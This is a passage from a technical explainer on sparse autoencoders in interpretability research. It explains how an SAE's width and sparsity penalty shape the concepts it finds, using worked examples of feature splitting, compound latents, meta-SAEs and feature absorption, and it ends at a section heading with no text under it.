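# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders, and whether the concepts they find depend on the instrument

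## What a sparse autoencoder does and which settings the researcher chooses

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can name. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a trained network computes its outputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies in language processing.

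The units of a trained SAE look like a list of concepts. One unit responds to Arabic script, another to DNA sequences, and another to Hebrew. The list also depends on settings the researcher chooses before training, such as the SAE's size. A larger SAE may have several narrow units where a smaller one had a single broad unit, which researchers call feature splitting.

### Why single neurons make poor units

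A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Trying to understand these layers one neuron at a time often fails because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

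The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this is French". According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors, and the activation vector is roughly the sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. A model that uses nearly perpendicular directions can represent more features, but they interfere with each other, because a measurement along one direction also picks up a little of the others.

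*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be checked by hand. Three arrows of length 1 lie on a flat sheet, 120 degrees apart, and each stands for a feature. If only the first feature is present, at strength 2, the activation vector is twice the first arrow, and the readings along the three arrows are 2, −1 and −1. Setting the negative readings to zero leaves 2, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths, so two dimensions have represented three features without loss. But if all three features are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel, the activation vector is zero, and no method can distinguish that input from one with no features. Superposition works when features are sparse, meaning few are present at once.

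Small networks find such arrangements in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

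How far this carries over to full-sized models is less certain. Shi and colleagues point out that a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Two features can lie on perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons, so that each neuron responds to both features even though the features don't overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. The standard SAE is still built on the linear hypothesis.

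### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector and computes a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the activation vector. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models, write the two steps as

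$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here x is the activation vector, W_enc is a table of weights with one row for each unit of the SAE, b_enc is a list of offsets, and σ is a function that sets negative or small values to zero. The result, f(x), holds one activation per unit. Each column of W_dec is a direction of length 1 in the model's activation space. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its unit's activation, plus a fixed offset b_dec. A latent is one unit together with its encoder row, which determines when it fires, and its decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when it does.

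Training adjusts all the weights to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible on a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. S measures how much latent activity the reconstruction used, and neither quantity is defined in terms of concepts. The researcher chooses the number λ, which sets how heavily latent activity is penalized.

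A small example illustrates the two terms of the loss. Suppose x = (3, 4) and an SAE has three latents, whose decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the encoder rows equal the decoder directions, with offsets −4, −5 and −1, and let b_dec be zero. Latent 1 gets 3 − 4 = −1, latent 2 gets 4 − 5 = −1, and latent 3 gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 4. σ replaces the negative values with zero, so f(x) = (0, 0, 4). The decoder returns 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2), which differs from x by (0.6, 0.8), a squared error of 1. If S is the sum of the activations and λ is 0.1, the loss is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4.

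Better weights could rebuild x with zero reconstruction error using either latent 3 alone at 5, or latents 1 and 2 together at 3 and 4. The sparsity term is 0.5 for the single latent and 0.7 for the pair, so the choice between the two descriptions depends on the penalty rather than the activation vector. If latent 1 fired on French and latent 2 on legal text, the penalty would favour one latent for French legal text over two latents that each mean something simpler. Over a whole corpus, however, the SAE also has to rebuild French novels and English statutes, and whether it has room for a separate latent for the combination depends on how many latents the researcher gave it.

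### The settings

That number is the width, also called the dictionary size. The Gemma Scope SAEs range from about 16,000 latents to about a million. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Some latents can die, meaning they stop firing, during training, which leaves fewer working latents than the stated width. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, and 7% die in a 16-million-latent SAE with them.

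Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on one input; a sparser SAE has a lower L0. Four rules for enforcing it are in common use:

- An L1 penalty charges λ times the sum of the activations. It also shrinks the latents that stay on: in the example above, the cheapest value for latent 3 is 4.95 rather than 5.
- TopK keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher fixes L0 directly.
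- BatchTopK makes the same cut over a whole batch of inputs, which leaves k as an average and lets one input use more latents than another.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets activations below it to zero, and charges for the number of active latents.

When people refer to an SAE's architecture, they largely mean which of these rules it uses, though some architectures also change the reconstruction objective. The researcher also picks the layer to study, the text to run through the model, how much of that text to use, and the seed, a number that fixes the random starting point of training.

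Researchers choose most of these settings deliberately, even where no theory determines the right value. The seed is arbitrary, since nobody has a reason to prefer one to another, and so is the order of the training examples. Lieberum and colleagues note that some training jobs in the Gemma Scope project ran faster than others, so different SAEs were not necessarily trained on the same data or in the same order. They accepted this for efficiency.

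Other quantities change when the researcher changes something else. With an L1 penalty or JumpReLU, the researcher sets λ and then measures the resulting L0. Leask and colleagues used the same penalty for all their GPT-2 SAEs, but L0 still rose from 35.2 at width 768 to 43.9 at width 12,288. Gemma Scope's narrowest SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens and its million-latent SAEs on 16 billion. A comparison between two widths can therefore also be a comparison of sparsity and training data, so a change in the latents may not be due to width alone.

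### How a latent gets its label

Training produces directions and thresholds, and the latents are named afterwards. To name a latent, someone collects the passages on which it fires most strongly, looks for what they share and writes a short description. An SAE has too many latents for people to do this for all of them, so a language model usually writes the descriptions. A second model can then test a description by using it alone to predict where the latent will fire in new text. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models write descriptions, and each tests the other's. To write a description, the model sees up to ten top-activating examples and five more from each quartile of the latent's nonzero activations.

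The examples from the lower quartiles matter because many polysemantic neurons seem to represent a single concept if one reads only their strongest examples, as Bricken and colleagues had found in earlier work. They therefore drew samples from the whole range of activation and had an annotator score them without knowing whether each came from a neuron or a latent. The median neuron scored 0 and the median latent scored 12, on a scale where they considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The annotator was one of the paper's authors and the sample was small (162 neurons and latents), but the gap is wide, and tests using a language model as the annotator also found the latents more interpretable.

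A label can still be wrong. Gao and colleagues discuss a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" received a high automatic score, although the latent doesn't fire on most uses of the word. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports incorrect automatic labels even among the latents that best predicted the answers in its test datasets. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a description as a hypothesis about when the latent fires, to be tested on new examples and near misses, which seems the right standard.

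### Latents and features

A latent is part of the SAE, while a feature, in the sense used above, is a property that the language model represents. An accurate label for a latent therefore doesn't establish that the model represents the concept. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define a feature as something that latents "may capture", but whether they do is disputed.

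Bricken and colleagues call the SAE's units "features", as does *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts. Lieberum and colleagues call them "latents" to distinguish them from the model's own features. The distinction matters when counting. Gemma Scope's main release contains more than 30 million latents, but many of them probably overlap, so the total does not show that Gemma 2 has 30 million features.

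Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature to check latents against. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would include "cat plus car". The second, a property that humans understand, is too narrow because a model might represent something people don't yet understand. They settled loosely on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular.

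### Tools for comparing latents with each other and with concepts

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two directions agree. For vectors a and b it is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

where the top multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom divides out their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the three-latent example, latent 3 has a similarity of 0.6 with latent 1 and 0.8 with latent 2. Researchers often match latents across two SAEs by the cosine of their decoder directions, which is cheap to compute. It is not the whole story, however. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can share a direction exactly and never fire on the same input, or fire in perfect proportion along perpendicular directions, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. They also compare latents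 by their effects on the model's output, so "the same latent" has at least three meanings.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activation vectors with known labels, such as French and not French. It provides a standard independent of the SAE because the researcher chooses the concept in advance. A successful probe shows that the property can be read linearly from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties can be read this way even from networks with random, untrained weights. Gao and colleagues use probes to test single latents. For each of 61 classification tasks, they fit a separate probe to every latent and keep the best one.

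Precision and recall describe how well a latent detects a concept. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data and 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic latent fires, so the latent's precision is 81%. Precision rises to 98% for strong activations and falls to 25% for the weakest. Its recall is worse. In their random examples, the latent did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different latent for Arabic script fired on exactly those five.

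Ablation tests what a latent does to the model's output by setting the latent's activation to zero, running the rest of the model and observing what changes. Because an SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, replacing the activation vector with an edited reconstruction mixes the effect of the latent with the effect of the SAE's errors. Adding the original error back fixes this, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also does. In the worked example the error was (0.6, 0.8), so switching off latent 3 should leave (0.6, 0.8) rather than (0, 0). When Bricken and colleagues ablated their Arabic latent, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. SAE training never uses the model's output, so this is evidence about the model as well as about the SAE. A null result is harder to interpret, because a second pathway in the model may have the same effect as the latent.

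The Arabic latent is among the method's best examples, and Bricken and colleagues picked it partly because it was easy to check. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. The choice of settings makes that question harder to leave open. Two teams can train SAEs with different settings on the same layer of the same model, reconstruct its activations about equally well, attach sensible labels to their latents and still get different lists of concepts. It is then unclear what either team has found.

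## Making the dictionary wider: splits, additions and compounds

Researchers have studied width longer than most other settings. A wider SAE splits broad latents, and it may also add latents for concepts that the narrower one missed or for combinations of concepts that the narrower one already had. These changes look alike on a list of labels, but they imply different things about what the latents are.

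### From 512 latents to 131,072

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs at widths from 512 to 131,072 on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. Their clearest case of splitting concerns base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits. At width 512, one latent seemed to fire on every token of base64 text. At width 4,096, three latents together covered the same tokens. One fired more on letters and another more on digits. The team saw no obvious rule for the third until they noticed that it fired on "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Its strongest examples contained strings that decode to ordinary text, unlike those of the other two. At width 16,384 there were many more base64 latents.

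Nobody had set out to look for encoded text, so the third latent counts in favour of the method. The digit latent is a more awkward case. It fires on digits, and it favours a digit as the next token much less than the letter latent does. Bricken and colleagues trace this to the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. It would have merged two digits in a row into a single token, so a one-digit token is never followed by another digit. The model's predictions do reflect the distinction between the two latents, but that distinction comes from how the text was tokenized and has little to do with base64.

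Latents for common words also split. At width 512, one latent fired on "the" in mathematical prose and favoured general continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem". At width 16,384, a latent for "the" in machine learning favoured "dataset" and "classifier", while one for abstract algebra favoured "quotient" and "subgroup". In one of the wider SAEs, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to "the" in different contexts.

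Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features" that an SAE would return with unlimited width. The true features would sit in tight clusters, and a narrow SAE would return one less specific latent for each cluster. The choice of width would then matter less than it seems to, because a narrow SAE would summarize a wide one. They held this view tentatively. They reported that the latents at one width both split and merge to form those at the next, so the latents at different widths do not form a tree. They also thought that some features might be continuous ranges rather than single directions, in which case there may be no correct number of features. They acknowledged that the L1 penalty might have produced the many versions of "the" by pushing the SAE too far towards sparsity.

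### What 34 million latents added

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. A San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger SAEs also added a group of latents about earthquakes near the San Francisco ones, while none of the closest latents in the smallest SAE seemed related to earthquakes.

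About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That left roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million working latents.

Templeton and colleagues also checked how completely the SAEs covered families of concepts. They gave the model a short phrase naming a concept, took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had Sonnet describe them. A person then judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE.

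Word frequency explained much of what was missing. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept was more likely than not to have its own latent once its frequency in the text exceeded a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion working latents. The SAEs and Sonnet were trained on very similar text, so the experiment can't show whether the frequency that matters is the one in the SAEs' training text or the one in Sonnet's.

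The width at which a concept first gets its own latent is therefore a poor guide to how basic the concept is for the model. A missing latent also doesn't mean that the reconstruction loses the concept. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. They thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains. They also call the set of features they found incomplete in the abstract of a version posted in May 2026.

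### Stitching two SAEs together

Leask and colleagues designed a procedure called SAE stitching to measure how common each kind of change is, which examples like San Francisco and the earthquakes can't show. They wanted to know whether SAEs find canonical units, which they define as unique, complete and indivisible. The average squared error fell from 2.72 in the narrowest of their eight GPT-2 SAEs to 1.14 in the widest. That improvement could come from information the narrow SAE had missed, or from a finer description of information it already had.

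The procedure compares a narrow SAE with a wider one trained on the same layer:

1. For each latent in the wider SAE, find the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the narrow SAE.
2. If that value is below 0.7, call the latent novel. Otherwise call it a reconstruction latent.
3. Insert the wider SAE's latents into the narrow SAE one at a time and measure how the reconstruction error changes.
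4. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the narrow SAE that it resembles above the cut-off. Each linked group is a possible swap, in which the wider SAE's latents replace the narrow SAE's.

Leask and colleagues compared an SAE of width 1,536 with one of width 768 and found that 657 of the larger SAE's latents (43%) were novel. Inserting a novel latent into the smaller SAE tended to lower the error, and inserting all of them lowered it by almost 10%. Inserting a reconstruction latent tended to raise the error, because the stitched SAE then added the same content twice. Retraining alone doesn't explain so many novel latents, because only 6% fell below the cut-off when the SAEs were of equal width.

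One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the narrow SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent fires, the narrow SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the wider SAE's error was only 0.29 higher. The same pattern held on average across all 657 novel latents, which is good evidence that the narrow SAE was missing something rather than representing it coarsely.

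Swapping had less consistent effects. It almost always lowered L0, so the wider SAE described the same material with fewer active latents. Leask and colleagues report in the main text that swaps also lowered the error on average, but according to an appendix caption, swaps generally raised it. Both could be true if a few large reductions outweighed many small increases, or if swaps helped only after the novel latents were in place. By adding the novel latents and then making the swaps, the researchers moved step by step from the 768-latent SAE to the 12,288-latent one, which suggests that these two groups of latents account for most of the difference between widths.

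The count of 657 depends on the cut-off. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs after looking at how similarity related to the change in error. In a simple case, 0.7 follows from the geometry. Suppose an activation vector has length 1 and lies along the wider SAE's latent, and the narrow SAE has one direction with cosine similarity c to it. The narrow SAE's best reconstruction has a squared error of 1 − c². After the wider SAE's latent is inserted, it supplies the whole vector, so the old latent's contribution is surplus and adds a squared error of c². Insertion therefore reduces the error when c² is less than 1 − c², or when c is below about 0.71.

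In a real SAE, several latents may each cover part of the same vector, and the lower cut-off for Gemma suggests that the simple case doesn't carry over. The result of comparing widths can also depend on the cut-off. If Leask and colleagues had used 0.7 for Gemma, they would have counted at least as many latents as novel, and probably more. Bricken and colleagues also chose a threshold for their maps of splitting. They linked latents whose activations had a similarity above roughly 0.4 because this kept the picture readable.

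### Why the loss favours compounds

Some reconstruction latents resembled more than one latent in the narrow SAE. Splitting alone wouldn't produce this, because a latent split from a broader one should resemble only that one. Leask and colleagues attribute it to the sparsity penalty, which can favour using a single latent for a combination such as French legal text or, in their own example, a colour and a shape.

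Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, and each of the six has its own direction of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. Every input has one colour and one shape, both at strength 1. The activation vector for a blue square is then b + s, where b is the direction for blue and s is the direction for square. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and shape, reconstructs this vector exactly with two latents active, each at strength 1. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the activations, which here is 2.

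An SAE with nine latents could instead have one for each combination. Because b and s are perpendicular, b + s has length √2. A decoder direction must have length 1, so the latent for blue squares has the direction (b + s)/√2 and fires at √2:

$$b + s = \sqrt{2}\,\cdot\,\frac{b+s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The reconstruction is again exact, but the sum of the activations has fallen from 2 to about 1.41, and the number of active latents from two to one. The nine compounds therefore have a lower loss with any penalty above zero, even if blue things are no more likely than others to be square. So a latent for blue squares is not evidence that the model treats blue squares as a unit.

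How much a compound reduces the sparsity penalty depends on the angle between the two directions and on the type of penalty. If the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the sum of the activations falls only from 2 to 1.73, but a penalty that counts active latents still falls by half. A TopK SAE with k = 2 gains nothing from compounds in this small example, because it can already reconstruct every input exactly. In a language model, where many features could fill the k places, a compound would free one of those places.

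An SAE with seven latents can't give each of the nine compounds its own latent, but it could keep the original six and use the seventh for the most common combination, say blue squares. The latents for blue and for square would then stop activating on blue squares, which is an example of feature absorption.

The spare latent could also go to a feature that the SAE has missed. Suppose λ is 0.1, the missed feature has strength 1, and latents fire at full strength. The compound lowers the loss by 0.1 × 0.59, or about 0.06, each time a blue square appears. A latent for the missed feature removes a squared error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.1, so it lowers the loss by 0.9 each time that feature appears. The compound is the better use of the latent if blue squares are more than about 15 times as common as the missed feature. Word frequencies vary by far more than a factor of 15, which may partly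 explain why the largest Claude SAE had eleven latents for San Francisco and none that the team could find for many of London's boroughs.

The same geometry shows a weakness in the stitching rule. A compound of two equal, perpendicular parts has a similarity of 0.71 with each of them, just above the cut-off. A compound of three such parts has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so the rule would classify it as novel even if the narrow SAE already had all three. Inserting such a latent would raise the error, however, so measuring the error can reveal the misclassification.

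### Taking latents apart with a second SAE

If wide SAEs contain compounds, it should be possible to recover the parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE, treating each direction as an activation vector. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, or meta-latents, and used about four of them on average to rebuild each direction.

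Their main example is a latent for Albert Einstein. Bart, Michael and Patrick, in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an informal account of the work by members of the same team, list its parts with their strengths:

| Meta-latent | Strength |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
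| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

Similarly, a latent for rugby decomposed into parts for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. One for the Android operating system decomposed into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest may not be random noise. With 49,152 directions and about four meta-latents for each, the average meta-latent contributes to about 85 directions. The meta-SAE can therefore represent little that belongs to one latent alone, and whatever is unique to Einstein will probably end up in the error. The table is consistent with this. Bart and colleagues remark that its physics is about electricity and energy, although Einstein's main subjects were relativity and quantum mechanics.

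Leask and colleagues also tested whether the parts made sense. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latent descriptions fitted them best. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance. The task was fairly easy because the four wrong answers came from random latents. For Einstein, the model had to rule out four unrelated subjects rather than similar people such as Edison. The meta-latent descriptions also weren't independent of the correct answers, because GPT-4o-mini wrote each one after seeing the descriptions of the latents that use that meta-latent.

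These results show that the directions in a wide SAE overlap in systematic ways that people can name, but they are weaker evidence that a latent is nothing more than its parts. Bart and colleagues point out that a model representing Einstein probably also represents that he was German and a physicist. Because these attributes always occur with Einstein, the sparsest solution is for the Einstein latent to include them. Its decoder direction would then be a compound even if the model also had a separate, indivisible feature for Einstein.

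Meta-latents may not be basic either. Bart and colleagues do not claim that they are the true atoms of the model's computation, and suspect that they are about as divisible as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width. Many meta-latents closely match latents in the 3,072-latent SAE. When the team replaced the meta-latents' directions with the nearest directions from smaller SAEs and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in wide SAEs are compositions of latents from narrow ones. But two SAEs of similar size might also find similar directions because each coarsely summarizes the same material. The match was incomplete, too. When Bart and colleagues linked latents of the wide SAE that shared a meta-latent, and then linked those that resembled the same latent in the 3,072-latent SAE, only 29% of the links agreed.

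The two methods can also give different results for the same latent. The Einstein latent's highest similarity with any latent in the 3,072-latent SAE is 0.39, so the stitching rule would class it as novel relative to that SAE, while the meta-SAE breaks it into familiar parts.

Editing the model provides some evidence that the parts matter. In the wide SAE for GPT-2, Tokyo and Paris each have a single latent, so swapping them changes everything about the city at once. With meta-latents, Bart and colleagues found a combination that made the model favour French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency while keeping the city in Japan. This was an informal study of three cities, and the team didn't check how the edits affected the rest of the model's behaviour. Still, it suggests that at least some of the parts can be changed separately, which would be surprising if they were only convenient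 labels.

### Whether the finest latents are the real ones

Splitting has two main explanations. One, conjectured by Bricken and colleagues, is that the finest latents match the model's real features and a narrow SAE blurs neighbouring features together. The other is that the broad latents match the real features and a wide SAE cuts them up, often by giving frequent combinations their own latents. Both would produce a cluster of San Francisco latents with similar directions and related labels, either because the model packs related features close together or because the latents share a San Francisco component. Similarity is the usual evidence for splitting, but it can't distinguish between these explanations.

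The number of broad latents that each specific latent descends from is more informative. Blurring suggests there should be one, whereas a compound should have at least two. Bricken and colleagues found latents merging as well as splitting, and Leask and colleagues found latents that resembled several in the narrower SAE. Both findings favour compounds for those latents, though a real feature could also lie between two clusters.

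The splits of a GPT-2 latent for "talk" are harder to interpret. Bart and colleagues trained another meta-SAE on the directions of all eight GPT-2 SAEs. At width 24,576, the "talk" latent used one meta-latent, for talking and speaking. At width 49,152, it had split into seven latents. All the descendants they list kept that meta-latent, and most added others, such as one for verbs used as nouns or one for phrases like "let's". Bart and colleagues suspect that this pattern largely reflects the meta-SAE's training data, even though it looks like a broad feature combining with grammatical ones. Directions from the narrower SAEs recur in that data at several widths, which they think makes those directions more likely to get their own meta-latents.

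A latent's effect on the model's output could provide a better test. If the model represented "the" and "physics" separately, its scores for the next word after "the" in a physics text would be the sum of a boost for words that usually follow "the" and a boost for words that usually appear in physics. Bricken and colleagues argue that a model might predict better with a dedicated feature, because it could then favour exactly the words that follow "the" in physics, and they believed this was true to some extent. Evidence for such a feature would have to be an effect that the sum can't reproduce. A latent that favours "Lagrangian" after "the" isn't enough, because the two separate features would together favour physics nouns as well.

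Tests with labelled concepts don't identify one best width either. Leask and colleagues had a classifier predict labels in eight datasets from a single latent, and the effect of width on accuracy varied by dataset. In a second test on two datasets, they removed latents to erase one concept while leaving others intact. Wider SAEs generally did worse, though not with every increase in width. They recommend choosing the width to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

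If the finest latents are the real features, splitting should also stop once the SAE has a latent for each of them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, December 2025) compares the problem to measuring a coastline. A shorter ruler follows more of the bends and gives a longer total, possibly without limit, and a wider SAE might likewise keep finding more features. The paper reports a test in a setting where the number of meaningful features has a known bound. Small networks with 64 hidden neurons learned three parity tasks, each asking whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. The team then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents, or 0.5 to 16 times the number of hidden neurons, and varied the L1 penalty from 0.01 to 10.

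They didn't simply count latents. They computed each latent's share of the total activation, p_i, and from the shares an effective number of features, F:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, F is about 2.6, because the rarely used latents count for less.

With a penalty of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the SAE grew, though a penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely. With a penalty of 0.01, F kept rising at every width tested. Bereska and colleagues interpret the plateau as measuring the network's own structure and the continued rise as spurious splitting.

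The plateau shows that the count need not grow forever, at least on a simple task, but it is weaker evidence that splitting stops. If a latent with a share of 0.1 splits into one with 0.099 and another with 0.001, F rises by only about 0.6%. An SAE could therefore keep producing rare, specialised latents while F stayed almost flat.

The rise at a weak penalty is also the opposite of what the colour-and-shape example would suggest, since the penalty is what makes compounds worthwhile there. The rise probably comes from a different kind of splitting. When extra activity is barely penalised, even a tiny improvement in reconstruction can justify another latent. If this is right, a researcher can't eliminate splitting just by lowering the penalty, because that would discourage compounds but encourage these small subdivisions.

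Bereska and colleagues describe penalties of 0.1 and above as appropriate, except for the extreme that suppresses everything. On the parity tasks, the known bound on meaningful features gives some support for that. Nobody knows the corresponding bound for a language model, so a researcher who saw the feature count level off at one penalty and keep rising at another would have no independent way to tell which penalty was right. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F to compare networks measured with identical SAE settings, not as a literal count of features.

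## Sparsity and nested concepts: why general latents go silent

A latent for blue squares takes up a place that the SAE could have used for something else. Combining nested concepts doesn't require an extra latent. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE with one latent for words that start with S and another for "short" can add the S direction to the "short" latent and keep the S latent off on that word. The reconstruction stays the same, and one latent is active instead of two.

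Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024, revised November 2025). They call the general concept the parent and the specific one the child if the child never occurs without the parent. Under absorption, the parent's latent has a sensible label but doesn't activate on some of the cases the label covers. Reading the examples that activate it most strongly won't reveal the gap, because they don't include the missing cases.

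### A toy model with a known answer

Chanin and colleagues first tested an SAE on synthetic data made from four features they had chosen. Each feature was a unit vector in a 50-dimensional space, perpendicular to the others, and was either absent or present at strength 1. Feature 0 appeared in 25% of inputs and each of the other three in 5%. The team trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million of these inputs. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one in its own latent.

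The team then made feature 1 a child of feature 0, so that it still appeared on 5% of inputs but only alongside feature 0. The parent's latent kept the correct decoder direction, but its encoder now fired only when the parent was present without the child. The child's encoder still detected the child correctly, but its decoder direction became a mixture of parent and child. The two unrelated features were recovered as cleanly as before. The SAE had as many latents as there were features, so a shortage of latents can't explain the result.

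Counting active latents shows what the SAE gained:

| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, faithful coding | Active latents, absorbed coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Parent alone | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The faithful coding uses an average of 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.30 active latents per input, and the absorbed coding uses 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.25. The unrelated features add 0.10 to both. Both codings can rebuild every input exactly, so any penalty on the number of active latents favours the absorbed one.

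With an L1 penalty the reduction is smaller, from an average of 0.30 to about 0.27, because a single latent for both directions has to fire at 1.41, as with the blue squares.

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss, by moving a fraction δ of the parent's direction into the child's latent and following the cost as δ goes from 0 to 1. Their proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, so it overstates the saving for SAEs with fixed-length directions. The conclusion survives the correction. With the length fixed at 1, the sum of the two activations on an input with both features is

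$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 with no absorption to 1.41 with full absorption. Since even a tiny amount of absorption lowers the cost, training doesn't have to get past a worse solution to reach it.

Real features vary in strength, which makes absorption partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the child's latent carried a roughly fixed amount of the parent's direction, about 0.78, and the parent's latent supplied the rest. On inputs with the child present, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 when the parent's true strength was 1.00 and at 0.12 when it was 0.90. At 0.75, the child's latent supplied slightly more than the parent's true strength, and because a latent's activation can't be negative, the parent's latent went silent.

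Absorption can also occur when nesting is imperfect. In another run, the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00 when both were present. When the child appeared alone, its latent wrongly added about 0.3 of the parent to the reconstruction. How much of this error is worth accepting should depend on how heavily activity is penalized, and *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs*, an informal post by the team, does report that absorption under imperfect nesting depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty.

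Replacing the L1 penalty with a fixed budget didn't remove the effect. The team trained a BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active latents per input on data with twelve features, and again found clear absorption. This happened because the data averaged 2.14 active features per input, slightly more than the budget: ten independent features at 15% each, a parent at 40%, and a child on 60% of the parent's inputs. With absorption, the SAE needs only 1.90 active latents per input. A budget of three would have been enough to represent each active feature with its own latent in this toy example, but a language model probably has enough active features that some shortage would remain.

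### The missing "short"

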